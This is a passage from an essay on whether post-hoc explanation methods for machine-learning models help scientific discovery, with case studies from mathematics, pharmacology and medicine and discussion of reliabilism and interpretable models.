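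They propose that an attribution method should credit an input only if the input is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals, integrated gradients, the usual versions of SHAP and the partial dependence plot all lack this property. A common test of faithfulness removes an input and checks whether the model's performance drops. Removing x2 raises the average squared error of the best estimate of z from 0 to 0.5 (assuming, as before, that z and the noise are normally distributed with variance 1). A method that credits x2 therefore passes the test, and a scientist may wrongly take this as confirmation that x2 is related to z.

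The confusion disappears once we say exactly what we want to know about each reading.

| Question | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| If this reading rises by 1 and the other stays fixed, how does the model's output change? | +1 | −1 |
| If we know only this reading and it is 1 higher, how does our best estimate of z change? | +0.5 | 0 |
| If we lose this reading and keep the other, how much does the average squared error grow? | 1 | 0.5 |
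| If someone tampers with this instrument so that it reads 1 higher, how does z change? | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that x2 is uninformative on its own. Laura's method gives the zero because, among cases with a given x2, x1 also averages x2, so the average output is x2 − x2 = 0. In the shop, the same calculation gives −1, because takings do not depend on costs. The method can distinguish the two situations because it uses the relation between the inputs, which is in neither the model nor its weights.

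The third row shows that x2 is informative once we know x1. If we know only that x1 is 5, our best estimate of z is 2.5. If we then learn that x2 is 3, we know that z is 2; if x2 is 1 instead, z is 4. In Wilming and colleagues' probabilistic terms, x2 is independent of z but becomes dependent on it given x1. So it is true both that x2 matters, if we already know x1, and that x2 has nothing to do with z, if we don't.

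Haufe and colleagues recommend a method called Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each input separately. It gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because the output, z, varies with x1 but not with x2. An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also distinguishes an input's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. It argues that only inputs statistically related to the target should count as important.

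This requirement is too strict as a general rule. Suppose a disease strikes people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and that half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half the carriers of either variant then fall ill, and so do half the non-carriers, so neither variant is associated with the disease on its own. Under the rule, a method would have to give both variants a score of zero, although together they determine who gets ill. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that scientists hope to use XAI to discover complex interactions between unknown genes. Requiring association is right for the question in the second row of the table, but not for the one in the third. Their broader recommendation, that researchers should formally state the question a method is meant to answer before they design it, avoids this problem.

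The last row contains zeros because instruments only record what is already there, so changing their readings has no effect on z, even though x1 is strongly associated with it. Someone with unlimited data and a perfect model could fill in the first three rows without knowing what the columns of numbers represented. To fill in the last row, they would need to know that x1 and x2 are instrument readings, or tamper with the instruments and see what happens to z.

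## Explanations as hypotheses to be tested: cases from the sciences

Many optimists think an explanation is useful enough if it suggests which experiment to do. On this modest view, a heat map or a list of Shapley values gives scientists a hypothesis to test in the ordinary way, but establishes nothing about nature by itself. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, so their argument doesn't threaten this view. But the view is only interesting if the hypotheses tend to be good ones, and to find that out we have to look at cases.

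### Three ways to explore

In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) describe three uses of XAI in subjects that scientists do not yet understand well. One is to find out what a model represents. If heat maps for a network that detects melanoma highlight freckles, the network is a poor model of cancer. But if they highlight a pattern that no dermatologist has noticed, the pattern may be a new sign of the disease.

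Zednik and Boelsen therefore classify Sullivan's link uncertainty as a kind of opacity, in which we don't know the reasons for a model's predictions. This seems only half right, because we know exactly how the model x1 − x2 uses its two inputs but still need to know something about the instruments to see that changing a reading has no effect on z.

Scientists can also use counterfactual explanations to suggest causes. Suppose a network predicts type 2 diabetes from medical records, and its counterfactuals for overweight patients lower the predicted risk by combining weight loss with an absence of sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing at night). Researchers might then test whether excess weight leads to diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen admit that such inferences are insecure, because the model may be false. They would be insecure even if the model were perfectly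 accurate, because the counterfactual changes only the patient's record, but they could still justify running a study.

The remaining use is in cognitive science, where a network that has learned the same task as a brain may use a similar method, so an explanation of the network is also a hypothesis about the brain. Cichy and colleagues showed people and a network the same 118 photographs of objects. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much the brain's responses to the two differed, and did the same for each layer of the network. The network's layers matched the stages of human vision, and the comparison provided new evidence that the parietal cortex helps to categorise objects. The match shows that the brain and the network treat the same objects as similar, but they could do so through quite different procedures.

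The brain study is real, but the diabetes example is hypothetical, as Zednik and Boelsen say. The diabetes example therefore illustrates what an explanation could contribute to science, but it isn't evidence of how often explanations do contribute.

### Discovery and justification

The idea that a good hypothesis can come from anywhere is much older than machine learning. Since Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s, philosophers have distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists think of a claim, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the ring structure, but chemists had other evidence for it.

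Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to deep networks. A scientist who presents a network's output as a finding needs to be able to assess the grounds for it, and opacity prevents this. But opacity does no harm if the output only helps her decide what to investigate and she justifies her conclusion by other means. Duede thinks philosophers are more pessimistic than scientists because they have mostly ignored this second use.

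In broad outline, researchers suppose that two things are connected and train a network to predict one from the other. If the network predicts better than chance, the two are probably connected. The researchers then study the network's behaviour for clues, form a hypothesis about the connection, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the network.

One of Duede's two examples is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.85, and the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known geophysical quantities, without using an XAI method, and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede concludes that the network had profound implications for the theory of earthquakes.

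That looks too generous, because in 2019, three years before Duede's paper, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo got about the same score from a simple statistical formula that used the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault slipped. The network's high score was therefore a much weaker reason to rebuild the theory around stress than it had seemed. Duede is still right that geophysicists can test a theory of stress without understanding the network. But the example also shows that a lead from an opaque model can be less promising than it appears, and that trying a simple model first is an easy way to find out.

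### What makes a test worth passing

Boge and Mosig agree that explanations need testing, and they say more than Duede about what counts as a test. They adopt the philosopher Heather Douglas's principle that an explanation is scientifically suspect unless it yields testable predictions. As a warning, they point to Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's complaint that some evolutionary biologists could invent an evolutionary purpose for any trait, and would tell another story if the first one failed. Someone with a heat map and a good knowledge of the subject can easily do the same. Boge and Mosig therefore require scientists to state their hypothesis precisely enough that they can say what result would make them give it up.

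They also require evidence from outside the data used to train and test the model. A high score on held-back images cannot show why the model succeeded, because those images may share whatever quirk the model relied on.

Boge and Mosig judge when such evidence counts by using Jonah Schupbach's account of how scientists eliminate rival explanations. In the 1820s Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. One explanation was that pollen is alive. Observing more pollen would not have helped rule this out, because the explanation predicted that it would jiggle too. Brown tried particles of lifeless matter, and they also jiggled. On Schupbach's account, new evidence E favours a hypothesis H over a rival H′ when the two compete, both explain the earlier observations, H explains E, and H′ would have explained the absence of E.

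Schupbach measures how well H explains E with the formula

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

where P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence turns up. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the evidence is irrelevant.

Boge and Mosig apply this to a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues, who trained a network to classify tissue images by whether they contained tumours. The network also produced activation maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for the classification. The natural hypothesis was that the highlighted regions were cancerous, and a rival was that they were just bright. To decide between these hypotheses, Schuhmacher and colleagues stained the tissue with hematoxylin and eosin, standard dyes that pathologists use to find tumours. The stained regions were consistent with the maps.

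How much this supports the hypothesis depends on how likely the result was under the rival hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and the stain will agree with the maps with a probability of 0.9 if they mark cancer but only 0.1 if they mark brightness. Agreement then raises the cancer hypothesis to 90 per cent and disagreement lowers it to 10, so its power is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. But if tumours usually look bright in these images, agreement might have a probability of 0.8 under the brightness hypothesis. The same result would then raise the cancer hypothesis only to 53 per cent, while disagreement would lower it to 33, so its power would be about 0.23. A better test would then be to look at bright tissue that is healthy.

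Schupbach's account is a useful guide to designing tests, but it covers only rival explanations that somebody has thought of. An explanation can survive every test against brightness and still be wrong because of something nobody considered.

Boge and Mosig point out that although the staining in the tumour study confirmed what the network was responding to, researchers learned nothing new about cancer from it. They find the same shortcoming in work by Wagner and colleagues on tumours with a defect in DNA repair, which respond differently to immune therapy. The network predicts the defect very accurately and produces eight heat maps for each image. One map highlighted regions rich in mucus, but doctors already connected mucus with the defect. Since researchers needed the known mechanism to make sense of the map, they could not also use the map to test that mechanism.

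### Caffeine and compounds with two targets

The case that Boge and Mosig consider a full success is from pharmacology. Some drug compounds act on one protein and others on two, and chemists want to know why. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to tell single-target from dual-target compounds for particular pairs of proteins. An earlier study had found that models trained on one pair usually did no better than guessing on another, so there seemed to be no general chemical feature that distinguished the two kinds of compound.

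Feldmann and colleagues computed Shapley values for the parts of each molecule and looked for parts that often ranked highly in correct dual-target predictions. For one pair of proteins, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor, the important parts together formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that a caffeine structure inside a larger molecule makes it act on both proteins. They then searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different set of caffeine-based compounds also acted on both. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is that dual-target behaviour really is connected to caffeine.

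The explanation helped by turning a long list of chemical features into one recognisable structure. But the test is weaker than Boge and Mosig suggest. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors, so half of the hypothesis was already in the textbooks. The 2008 study had also established the other half for some compounds, 13 years before anyone computed the Shapley values. And a literature search is a weak test of a hypothesis if the researchers are looking for studies that support it.

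The same data also give reason to qualify the causal claim. A few compounds contained the caffeine structure but acted on only one of the proteins, and the models misclassified almost all of them. This is good evidence that the models relied on the caffeine structure, but equally good evidence that the structure alone isn't enough to make a compound act on both proteins. As a better test, Boge and Mosig propose comparing a large and varied group of compounds that contain the structure with a similar group that don't.

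### Knots and permutations

Mathematics has the most convincing cases, partly because a proof establishes the result with certainty. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Mathematicians knew little about how the two kinds of invariant were related.

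Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole-number algebraic invariant, from a list of its geometric invariants. It was right for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with 25 per cent by chance. For each geometric input, they then calculated how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in it, ignoring the direction of the response and averaging over all the knots. The error responded most strongly to the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. A new network that received only these three inputs did just as well as the first.

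The mathematicians found that the best way to combine the three was a quantity they named the natural slope, the real part of λ/μ. A straight-line model that used the slope alone was also right 78 per cent of the time. They conjectured that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. This agreed with several large datasets, but it was false, and they were able to build counterexamples out of braids. They revised it to

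|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³,

where σ is the signature, vol the volume, c a constant and inj another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius, which had also ranked high on the network's list. They proved this version.

Duede uses the same case and denies that the explanation method added anything of epistemic importance. The network doesn't appear in the proof, and in his view the gradients supplied only "computational expediency", because researchers could instead have searched for the inputs that predict best. He is right that such a search was possible. With 20 inputs, for example, they could have found the best single input, then the best second input to add to it, and then the best third, by training 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 networks.

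But saving time matters a lot in discovery, so it is odd to disregard it. The gradients also had an advantage over the simplest alternative, a linear regression on the original inputs. Suppose λ is 20. If μ is 1 + 2i, the slope is 20 × 1/(1² + 2²) = 4, and if μ is 1 + 3i, it is 20 × 1/(1² + 3²) = 2, so raising the imaginary part lowers the slope. If the real part is −1 instead, the same change raises the slope from −4 to −2. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of knot, a linear regression would give the imaginary part a weight of about zero. The network can represent this relation, and because Davies and colleagues ignored the sign of each gradient, the effects did not cancel.

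In the same paper, an explanation contributed more to a result about permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Mathematicians attach a polynomial to certain pairs of permutations. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, one can calculate this polynomial from an unlabelled diagram of points and arrows, without knowing which permutation each point stands for. The larger diagrams have hundreds of thousands of points, so patterns in them are hard to see. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the diagrams fairly well, and the researchers used gradients to find the points that mattered most to its predictions.

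The researchers counted the arrows among those points and found that one type, which stands for swaps involving the first or last place in the list, was more common than expected. The pattern held when they trained the network ten times, although they had never given it the types of the arrows. While thinking about why, they found a way to split every diagram into two simpler parts and proved that these parts determine the polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this kind gives the right polynomial, and checked this on about three million diagrams. If true, the conjecture would settle the old question.

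Duede's objection that a simple search would have been enough is much less plausible for this result than for the knot result, because nobody had a short list of candidates to search and the overrepresented arrows were not an obvious thing to look for. Mathematicians still had to work out what the arrows meant.

### A class of antibiotics

Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, summarise a project in which the explanation helped to choose what to test in the laboratory. Their team measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they killed human cells. The team trained neural networks on the results and used them to score 12,076,365 further compounds. They then removed those that looked inactive, toxic, unsuitable as medicines or too similar to known drugs, which left 3,646.

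To explain a molecule's high score, a search program repeatedly deleted atoms and bonds from it and looked for a small fragment that still accounted for much of the score. The researchers call such a fragment a rationale. They computed rationales for 380 compounds, tested these compounds in the laboratory, and focused on two that shared a promising fragment. Both worked against bacteria, including MRSA, that resist several existing drugs, and one reduced MRSA infections in two mouse experiments.

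The hypothesis was that the fragment marks a whole class of antibiotics. A class is more useful than a single active compound because chemists can keep the fragment and vary the rest. But two active compounds that share a fragment also both scored highly and passed the same filters. To isolate the rationale's contribution, one would want to compare them with compounds that score equally well but lack the fragment. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, but that approach includes the networks and filters as well as the rationales.

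An earlier antibiotic discovery was made without any explanation of the model's predictions. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, a paper from October 2026, recounts how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds and found halicin, an antibiotic with a new mechanism of action. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review from May 2026, treats the work by Wong's team as a significant advance over such "black-box" methods, on the grounds that the halicin study lacked a mechanistic explanation. This overstates the contrast, since Wong and Collins describe their own models as "mechanism agnostic". They report that their compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterium's membrane, which a high-scoring fragment cannot reveal.

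### Fat cells in the pancreas

The most recent case is the diabetes study that Oh relies on. Klein's team first released it in 2024, and the journal version, *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, appeared in February 2026. In Oh's account of the earlier version, the researchers stained slices of pancreas with six markers, each for a different kind of tissue, and trained networks to tell whether a slice came from someone with type 2 diabetes. Attribution methods and attention maps then showed which parts of the tissue the networks had used.

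The maps led the researchers to measure how far fat cells lie from the islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells). The distances were shorter in people with diabetes, and the association was statistically significant in a model that adjusted for patients' characteristics, the group they came from and the staining method. They made similar measurements of scar tissue and islet shape.

Measuring the distance was an improvement on looking at heat maps, because the result could have counted against the hypothesis. But Oh doesn't mention using a new group of patients for the test. If the networks learned from the same patients, a chance pattern in their tissue could have produced both the heat maps and the association.

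The researchers also suggest that fat cells release substances that impair the islets. On Schupbach's account, this suggestion still needs to be tested against the rival hypothesis that diabetes causes fat to build up around the islets, which would predict the same short distances. One might do this by exposing healthy islets to fat cells in the laboratory, or by examining tissue from people who had not yet developed the disease.

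Oh emphasizes another finding even more. Most research on type 2 diabetes concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network used markers for two other types of islet cell and for nerves. This is surprising and may well be important. However, a large part of the evidence is that networks with those markers predicted better than networks with a beta-cell marker, which one can learn just by comparing their scores. The explanation methods therefore contributed less to the finding about nerves than to the one about fat cells.

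### Explanations that expose a faulty model

A hypothesis about the model is much easier to test than a hypothesis about a disease. When saliency maps suggested that their COVID-19 networks relied on the left and right markers in chest X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues could check this by swapping markers between images. No patients had to take part, and there was little doubt about what the result meant.

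The explanation was very useful here because the networks' poor performance at new hospitals could not reveal what was wrong with them, whereas the maps pointed to something specific that the researchers could alter. As with the hospital tags in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations can't be relied on to reveal every such fault. But when a map does point to a possible fault, checking it takes little effort, and suggesting faults to check is probably the safest use of post-hoc explanation in science.

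### Who counts the failures?

A pessimist can accept all of these cases and remain unimpressed, because researchers publish the leads that worked and philosophers then pick the most striking of those. Suppose 200 teams each test one hypothesis suggested by a heat map, and 5 per cent of the hypotheses are true. There would be ten successes to write about, more than enough for a paper like Duede's, while the 190 failures would go unreported.

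The optimists' samples are small. Oh concedes that the defence of post-hoc methods rests mainly on a single empirical study. Duede has two cases, and a simple formula had undermined one of them before the paper came out. Boge and Mosig found only one of their three cases fully satisfactory, and that one has the weaknesses described above.

The usual reply is that a few successes are enough to show that post-hoc explanations can help science, and the result about permutations would be hard to dismiss as luck. But a few successes don't help a biologist decide whether to spend a year following up a heat map.

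### Explanations that fit expectations

According to Oh, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors raise a different worry about medicine, that confirmation bias leads people to read too much into explanations that may be unreliable. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on a scan tends to assume that the network detected whatever she would have noticed there.

Oh replies that human experts have the same bias, so if it were a reason to reject AI explanations, we would have to reject experts' explanations too and rely only on fixed if-then rules. This doesn't answer the objection, because the bias is in the person who reads the explanation, and an AI explanation only adds another occasion for it. Oh also makes a better suggestion, that XAI needs safeguards like those the sciences have developed against bias elsewhere.

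In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2025), Mengaldo compares what he calls the machine view, meaning the data that mattered most to an accurate model, with what scientists already believe. If the two agree, scientists have learned nothing new but have more reason to trust the model. If they differ, there may be something to discover. In his thought experiment, a network forecasts heatwaves in Indochina, and the explanation shows that it relies mainly on rising temperatures over the previous two days and, to a lesser extent, on high pressure and water vapour. Meteorologists already knew that these precede heatwaves, so there is nothing to follow up.

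Mengaldo's scheme encourages scientists to investigate surprises, which works against confirmation bias. But the machine view can also differ from scientists' existing views because the explanation is wrong or the model is using a shortcut, and the two can agree by accident. To guard against this, Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable. Mengaldo also assumes that the model has learned causes and not just correlations, which takes for granted most of what a scientist would want to find out.

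Zednik and Boelsen unintentionally show how expectations can mislead. They say that a network that predicts type 2 diabetes from a patient's weight has a good reason for its prediction, while one that uses age has a bad reason, because age is only a spurious correlate. But doctors regard age as a risk factor for the disease. A researcher who shared Zednik and Boelsen's view, and kept only the explanations that seemed sensible to her, would have rejected the one based on age.

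Researchers could control for the bias fairly simply by writing down what they expect before they see the explanation. They could also mix genuine heat maps with maps from a network whose weights are random, and ask experts to interpret all of them without knowing which are which. If the experts find equally good biological stories for the random network's maps, their stories about the genuine ones are worth very little.

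### If the test does all the work

The remaining objection to the modest position is that if an independent test provides all the justification, the explanation provides none, and a heat map justifies a hypothesis no more than Kekulé's daydream did. Duede would accept this, since he argues more or less the same thing. It is also true of mathematical theorems, because once there is a proof, it doesn't matter where the conjecture came from.

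Most scientific tests are less conclusive than a proof, however, so how confident a scientist should be in a hypothesis that passes depends partly on its source. Suppose a test passes 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the hypotheses from one source are true, but only 2 per cent of those from another. Out of 1,000 hypotheses from the first source, 160 true ones and 40 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 from the second, 16 true ones and 49 false ones will pass, so the chance is only about 25 per cent.

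Discovery and justification are not as separate as Duede makes them. If post-hoc explanations are a good source of hypotheses, a hypothesis that comes from one is more credible even before it is tested. If they are a poor source, scientists should demand stronger tests. Nobody knows yet which is true, because nobody has measured how often such hypotheses turn out to be right.

### A fair comparison

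None of the cases compares explanations with simpler ways of getting ideas, which would be the most informative comparison. Lynn Silver, a consultant whom *Nature* asked to comment on the antibiotic study, thought the system might well improve the odds of finding new classes of antibiotic "compared with random screening". Random screening is a low standard, because chemists have other ways to choose compounds, including the networks' scores.

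A proper trial would give several methods the same data and budget. One group of researchers might get a deep network with its explanations, another the network's predictions alone, a third an ordinary regression or a short decision tree, and a fourth only their own expertise. A fifth group, given explanations from a network with random weights, would be a useful placebo control in case any suggestive picture helps experts think. Each group would have to submit the same number of hypotheses before testing began, and people who did not know where the hypotheses came from would test all of them, including the unpromising ones.

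Besides counting correct hypotheses, the judges would have to ask whether each one was new, because a group could otherwise score well by proposing what everyone already believes. For novelty, they would give a great deal of credit to the split in the permutation diagrams but little to the hypothesis about caffeine and adenosine.

Such a trial would need about 435 hypotheses from each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10 and 5 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing that many is infeasible for theorems about knots, or for hypotheses about diabetes that each take years to test, but it is realistic for antibiotics. Wong's team tested 39,312 compounds just to train its networks, and a few thousand more would be enough to compare compounds chosen for their rationales with compounds chosen for their scores alone.

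## Alternatives to post-hoc explanation

Many pessimists would adopt an alternative without waiting for the results of such a trial. Some would have scientists rely on opaque models that have proved reliable and stop asking how they work. Others would replace opaque models with ones that people can understand, or examine the networks' components to find out what they do.

### Trusting a model because it is reliable

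Computational reliabilism is the most developed version of the first proposal. It comes from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, and Buijsman and Durán note that it also applies to machine learning. On this view, if a scientist believes a result because a reliable model produced it, her belief is justified, even if no one can follow the computation.

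Someone still has to show that the model is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for this. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program does the calculation its makers intended and that the results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold when the model's assumptions or conditions change. The other two are the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

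Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts indicators of reliability into technical performance, scientific practice and the social process by which a community comes to accept a method. He compares a model to a microscope. We trust microscopes because their makers used the laws of optics, because trained observers know what they are looking at, and because other scientists can accept or reject what the observers report. Oh describes Durán's view as frequentist, meaning that reliability is the share of outputs that are true. But Durán now says he prefers to define reliability as a propensity, so that a model is reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

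Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They add that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis but not in acting on it, since the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants. Knoks and Raleigh report that Babic and colleagues similarly want regulators to require reliable performance instead of explanations, partly because a duty to explain could keep the more complex and accurate models out of hospitals.

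This is sensible advice for a regulator deciding whether to allow a device. Lind's evidence that lemons cure scurvy was a good enough reason to give them to sailors, even though nobody knew about vitamin C.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

Durán's main example is meant to show that reliability is more than a high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not just memorised the photographs. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

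Durán thinks that this network's classification of a face doesn't justify anyone in believing that the person is a criminal, and that computational reliabilism can explain why. The network did well on technical tests, but no accepted science connects the shape of a face with crime. He argues that people who look only at the network's inner workings would find the functions that produced each classification and wrongly take them as a justification.

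Durán is right about the network, but his example favours reliabilism less clearly than he suggests. A score on photographs is evidence about the network's performance, not its inner workings, so it belongs with Durán's own technical indicators. Information about what the network used was also helpful here. Wu and Zhang reported that the curve of the upper lip differed between criminals and non-criminals. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that one would expect this if the non-criminals were smiling slightly, as people often do in pictures they choose for a website. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could reply in this way.

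The example also exposes a gap in the theory. Technical performance counted in favour of the network and background science counted against it, and Durán says the science should take precedence. But Buijsman and Durán admit that computational reliabilism does not specify how to combine the indicators, or how to determine the range of cases for which a model is reliable.

### Inputs unlike the training data

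That range matters because a track record is evidence about new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Buijsman and Durán cite studies in which image classifiers failed when an object appeared in an unusual place or pose. Suppose a network is wrong about 1 per cent of familiar cases and half of unfamiliar ones. If 2 per cent of the test cases are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 2 per cent. At a hospital where 40 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, its error rate would be about 21 per cent.

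Knoks and Raleigh agree with the pessimists that a track record is sometimes enough. They think relying on one carries little risk for a network that examines standardised scans of a single organ, and much more where inputs vary a lot. Robustness analysis ought to help, but they call it "only a promissory note" until someone specifies which conditions to vary when testing a deep network.

The two instruments show why this is difficult. The model h = x1 − x2 has had no error so far because both instruments pick up the same noise, which cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Suppose a technician moves the instruments into separate rooms, so their noise becomes independent. Each instrument gives the same range of readings as before, so no single reading looks unusual. But the noise no longer cancels, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. Ignoring both instruments and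 always guessing 0 would give an error of only 1.

A reliabilist could catch this by monitoring the correlation between the two readings, which would fall from about 0.7 to 0. But that would take a fair number of readings, and someone would have to think of checking it. A technician who knew why the subtraction worked would not have moved the instruments.

A scientist often also wants to know why the prediction is true. If computational reliabilism succeeds, it justifies her belief that a protein has a certain shape, but it doesn't help her understand how the protein got that shape. This counts against the view that scientists lose nothing by giving up explanation, but hardly against computational reliabilism itself, which Durán offers as an account of when to believe an output. He treats scientific explanation as a separate problem.

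### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliability is not enough even for belief. Modern research depends on teams in which nobody can check everything. A biologist may use a statistician's analysis without being able to follow it, so she has to trust that the statistician was honest and careful. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing this trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, such as relying on a rope to hold.

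Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but on the usual view they are trusting the people who built them, who know how the instruments work and can answer for them. Koskinen argues that no one can answer for a deep network in this way, because not even its developers know everything that matters to its output. Nor can anyone take informed responsibility for value judgments hidden in its classifications. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs. But she objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance, so their account still leaves no one who can answer for the network.

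She also considers treating a scientist and a network as a single "extended" agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard's version requires the human to be able to monitor the instrument, which is impossible with the network. Andy Clark's version drops that requirement, but then neither the scientist nor the network can answer for what the network does.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" has two meanings. It could require fully understanding a system's inner workings, or only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters thinks is too demanding. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they can't follow what goes on in the child's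 brain. Scientists don't fully know how their own minds reach a conclusion either, so on the first meaning nobody could take responsibility for any research.

Koskinen answered that a scientist who classifies data can at least describe her criteria when asked. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters compares this with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. She can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. Developers can do much the same for a network, using a heat map to highlight parts of the scan. Besides accuracy, Peters requires that experts validate the model, scientists help design it, developers keep monitoring it, and its post-hoc explanations be understandable and sufficiently faithful.

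Peters seems right that Koskinen's standard would rule out human scientists too. But his last condition makes his solution depend on post-hoc explanation, so it is not an alternative and has the same problems. He suggests, for instance, that developers can be more confident in an explanation if LIME and SHAP agree, but the two methods work in similar ways and may make the same mistakes. His other suggestion, hiding the highlighted features to see whether the model does worse, is a better test.

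The comparison with the radiologist is also not exact, as Peters partly acknowledges. If the radiologist says she relies on the plaques, she can deliberately rely on them next time, but a heat map doesn't change how the network processes the next scan unless a developer changes the network.

Ortmann (2025) offers a simpler reply in *Of Opaque Oracles*, using AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. He argues that scientists don't have to trust that anyone understands the network, as long as careful tests have established its reliability and they can trust the people who did the testing. AlphaFold 2 fits this description well because it succeeded in a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so its developers could not have tuned it to the answers. This reply keeps the most plausible part of Koskinen's view, that somebody has to answer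 for the result. The testers can do that without knowing how the network works, though only for the kinds of protein they tested.

Zakharova goes further and argues that the principles AlphaFold has learned are scientific knowledge, even if no human knows them, because the network plays the right role in the collective work of science. But even if they count as knowledge, principles that no scientist knows do not help a biologist understand why a protein chain folds.

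### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using inherently interpretable models. Critics usually object that these models are less accurate, but Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim, which Peters quotes, is limited to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a count of previous arrests. With such data, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

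Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her collaborators used records from Broward County, Florida, to train a model that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

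That is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about deep networks. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and neither model predicts reoffending very well.

Rudin also argues more generally from the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that are almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Scientists therefore have good reason to look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one, but they may not find one if the set is small or contains only complicated models.

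Comparisons on scientific data have often supported Rudin's position. Tiago Janela and Jürgen Bajorath reported in 2022 that looking up the most similar known compounds predicted how strongly a compound acts on a protein about as well as complex machine-learning models did. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested deep networks that predict what happens in a cell when researchers alter the activity of its genes. Five of the networks were foundation models, large networks trained on data from great numbers of cells. For experiments that activated two genes at once, none of the deep networks did better than a simple method that added up the effects of activating each gene alone, measured on a logarithmic scale.

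Results like these affect the debate about explanation as well as the choice of model. A biologist might compute Shapley values for one of those networks to learn how genes interact, but there is little evidence that a network has learned about interactions if it cannot outperform addition, which ignores them. The same kind of comparison undermined the earthquake example, in which a short formula matched a network's forecasts of aftershocks.

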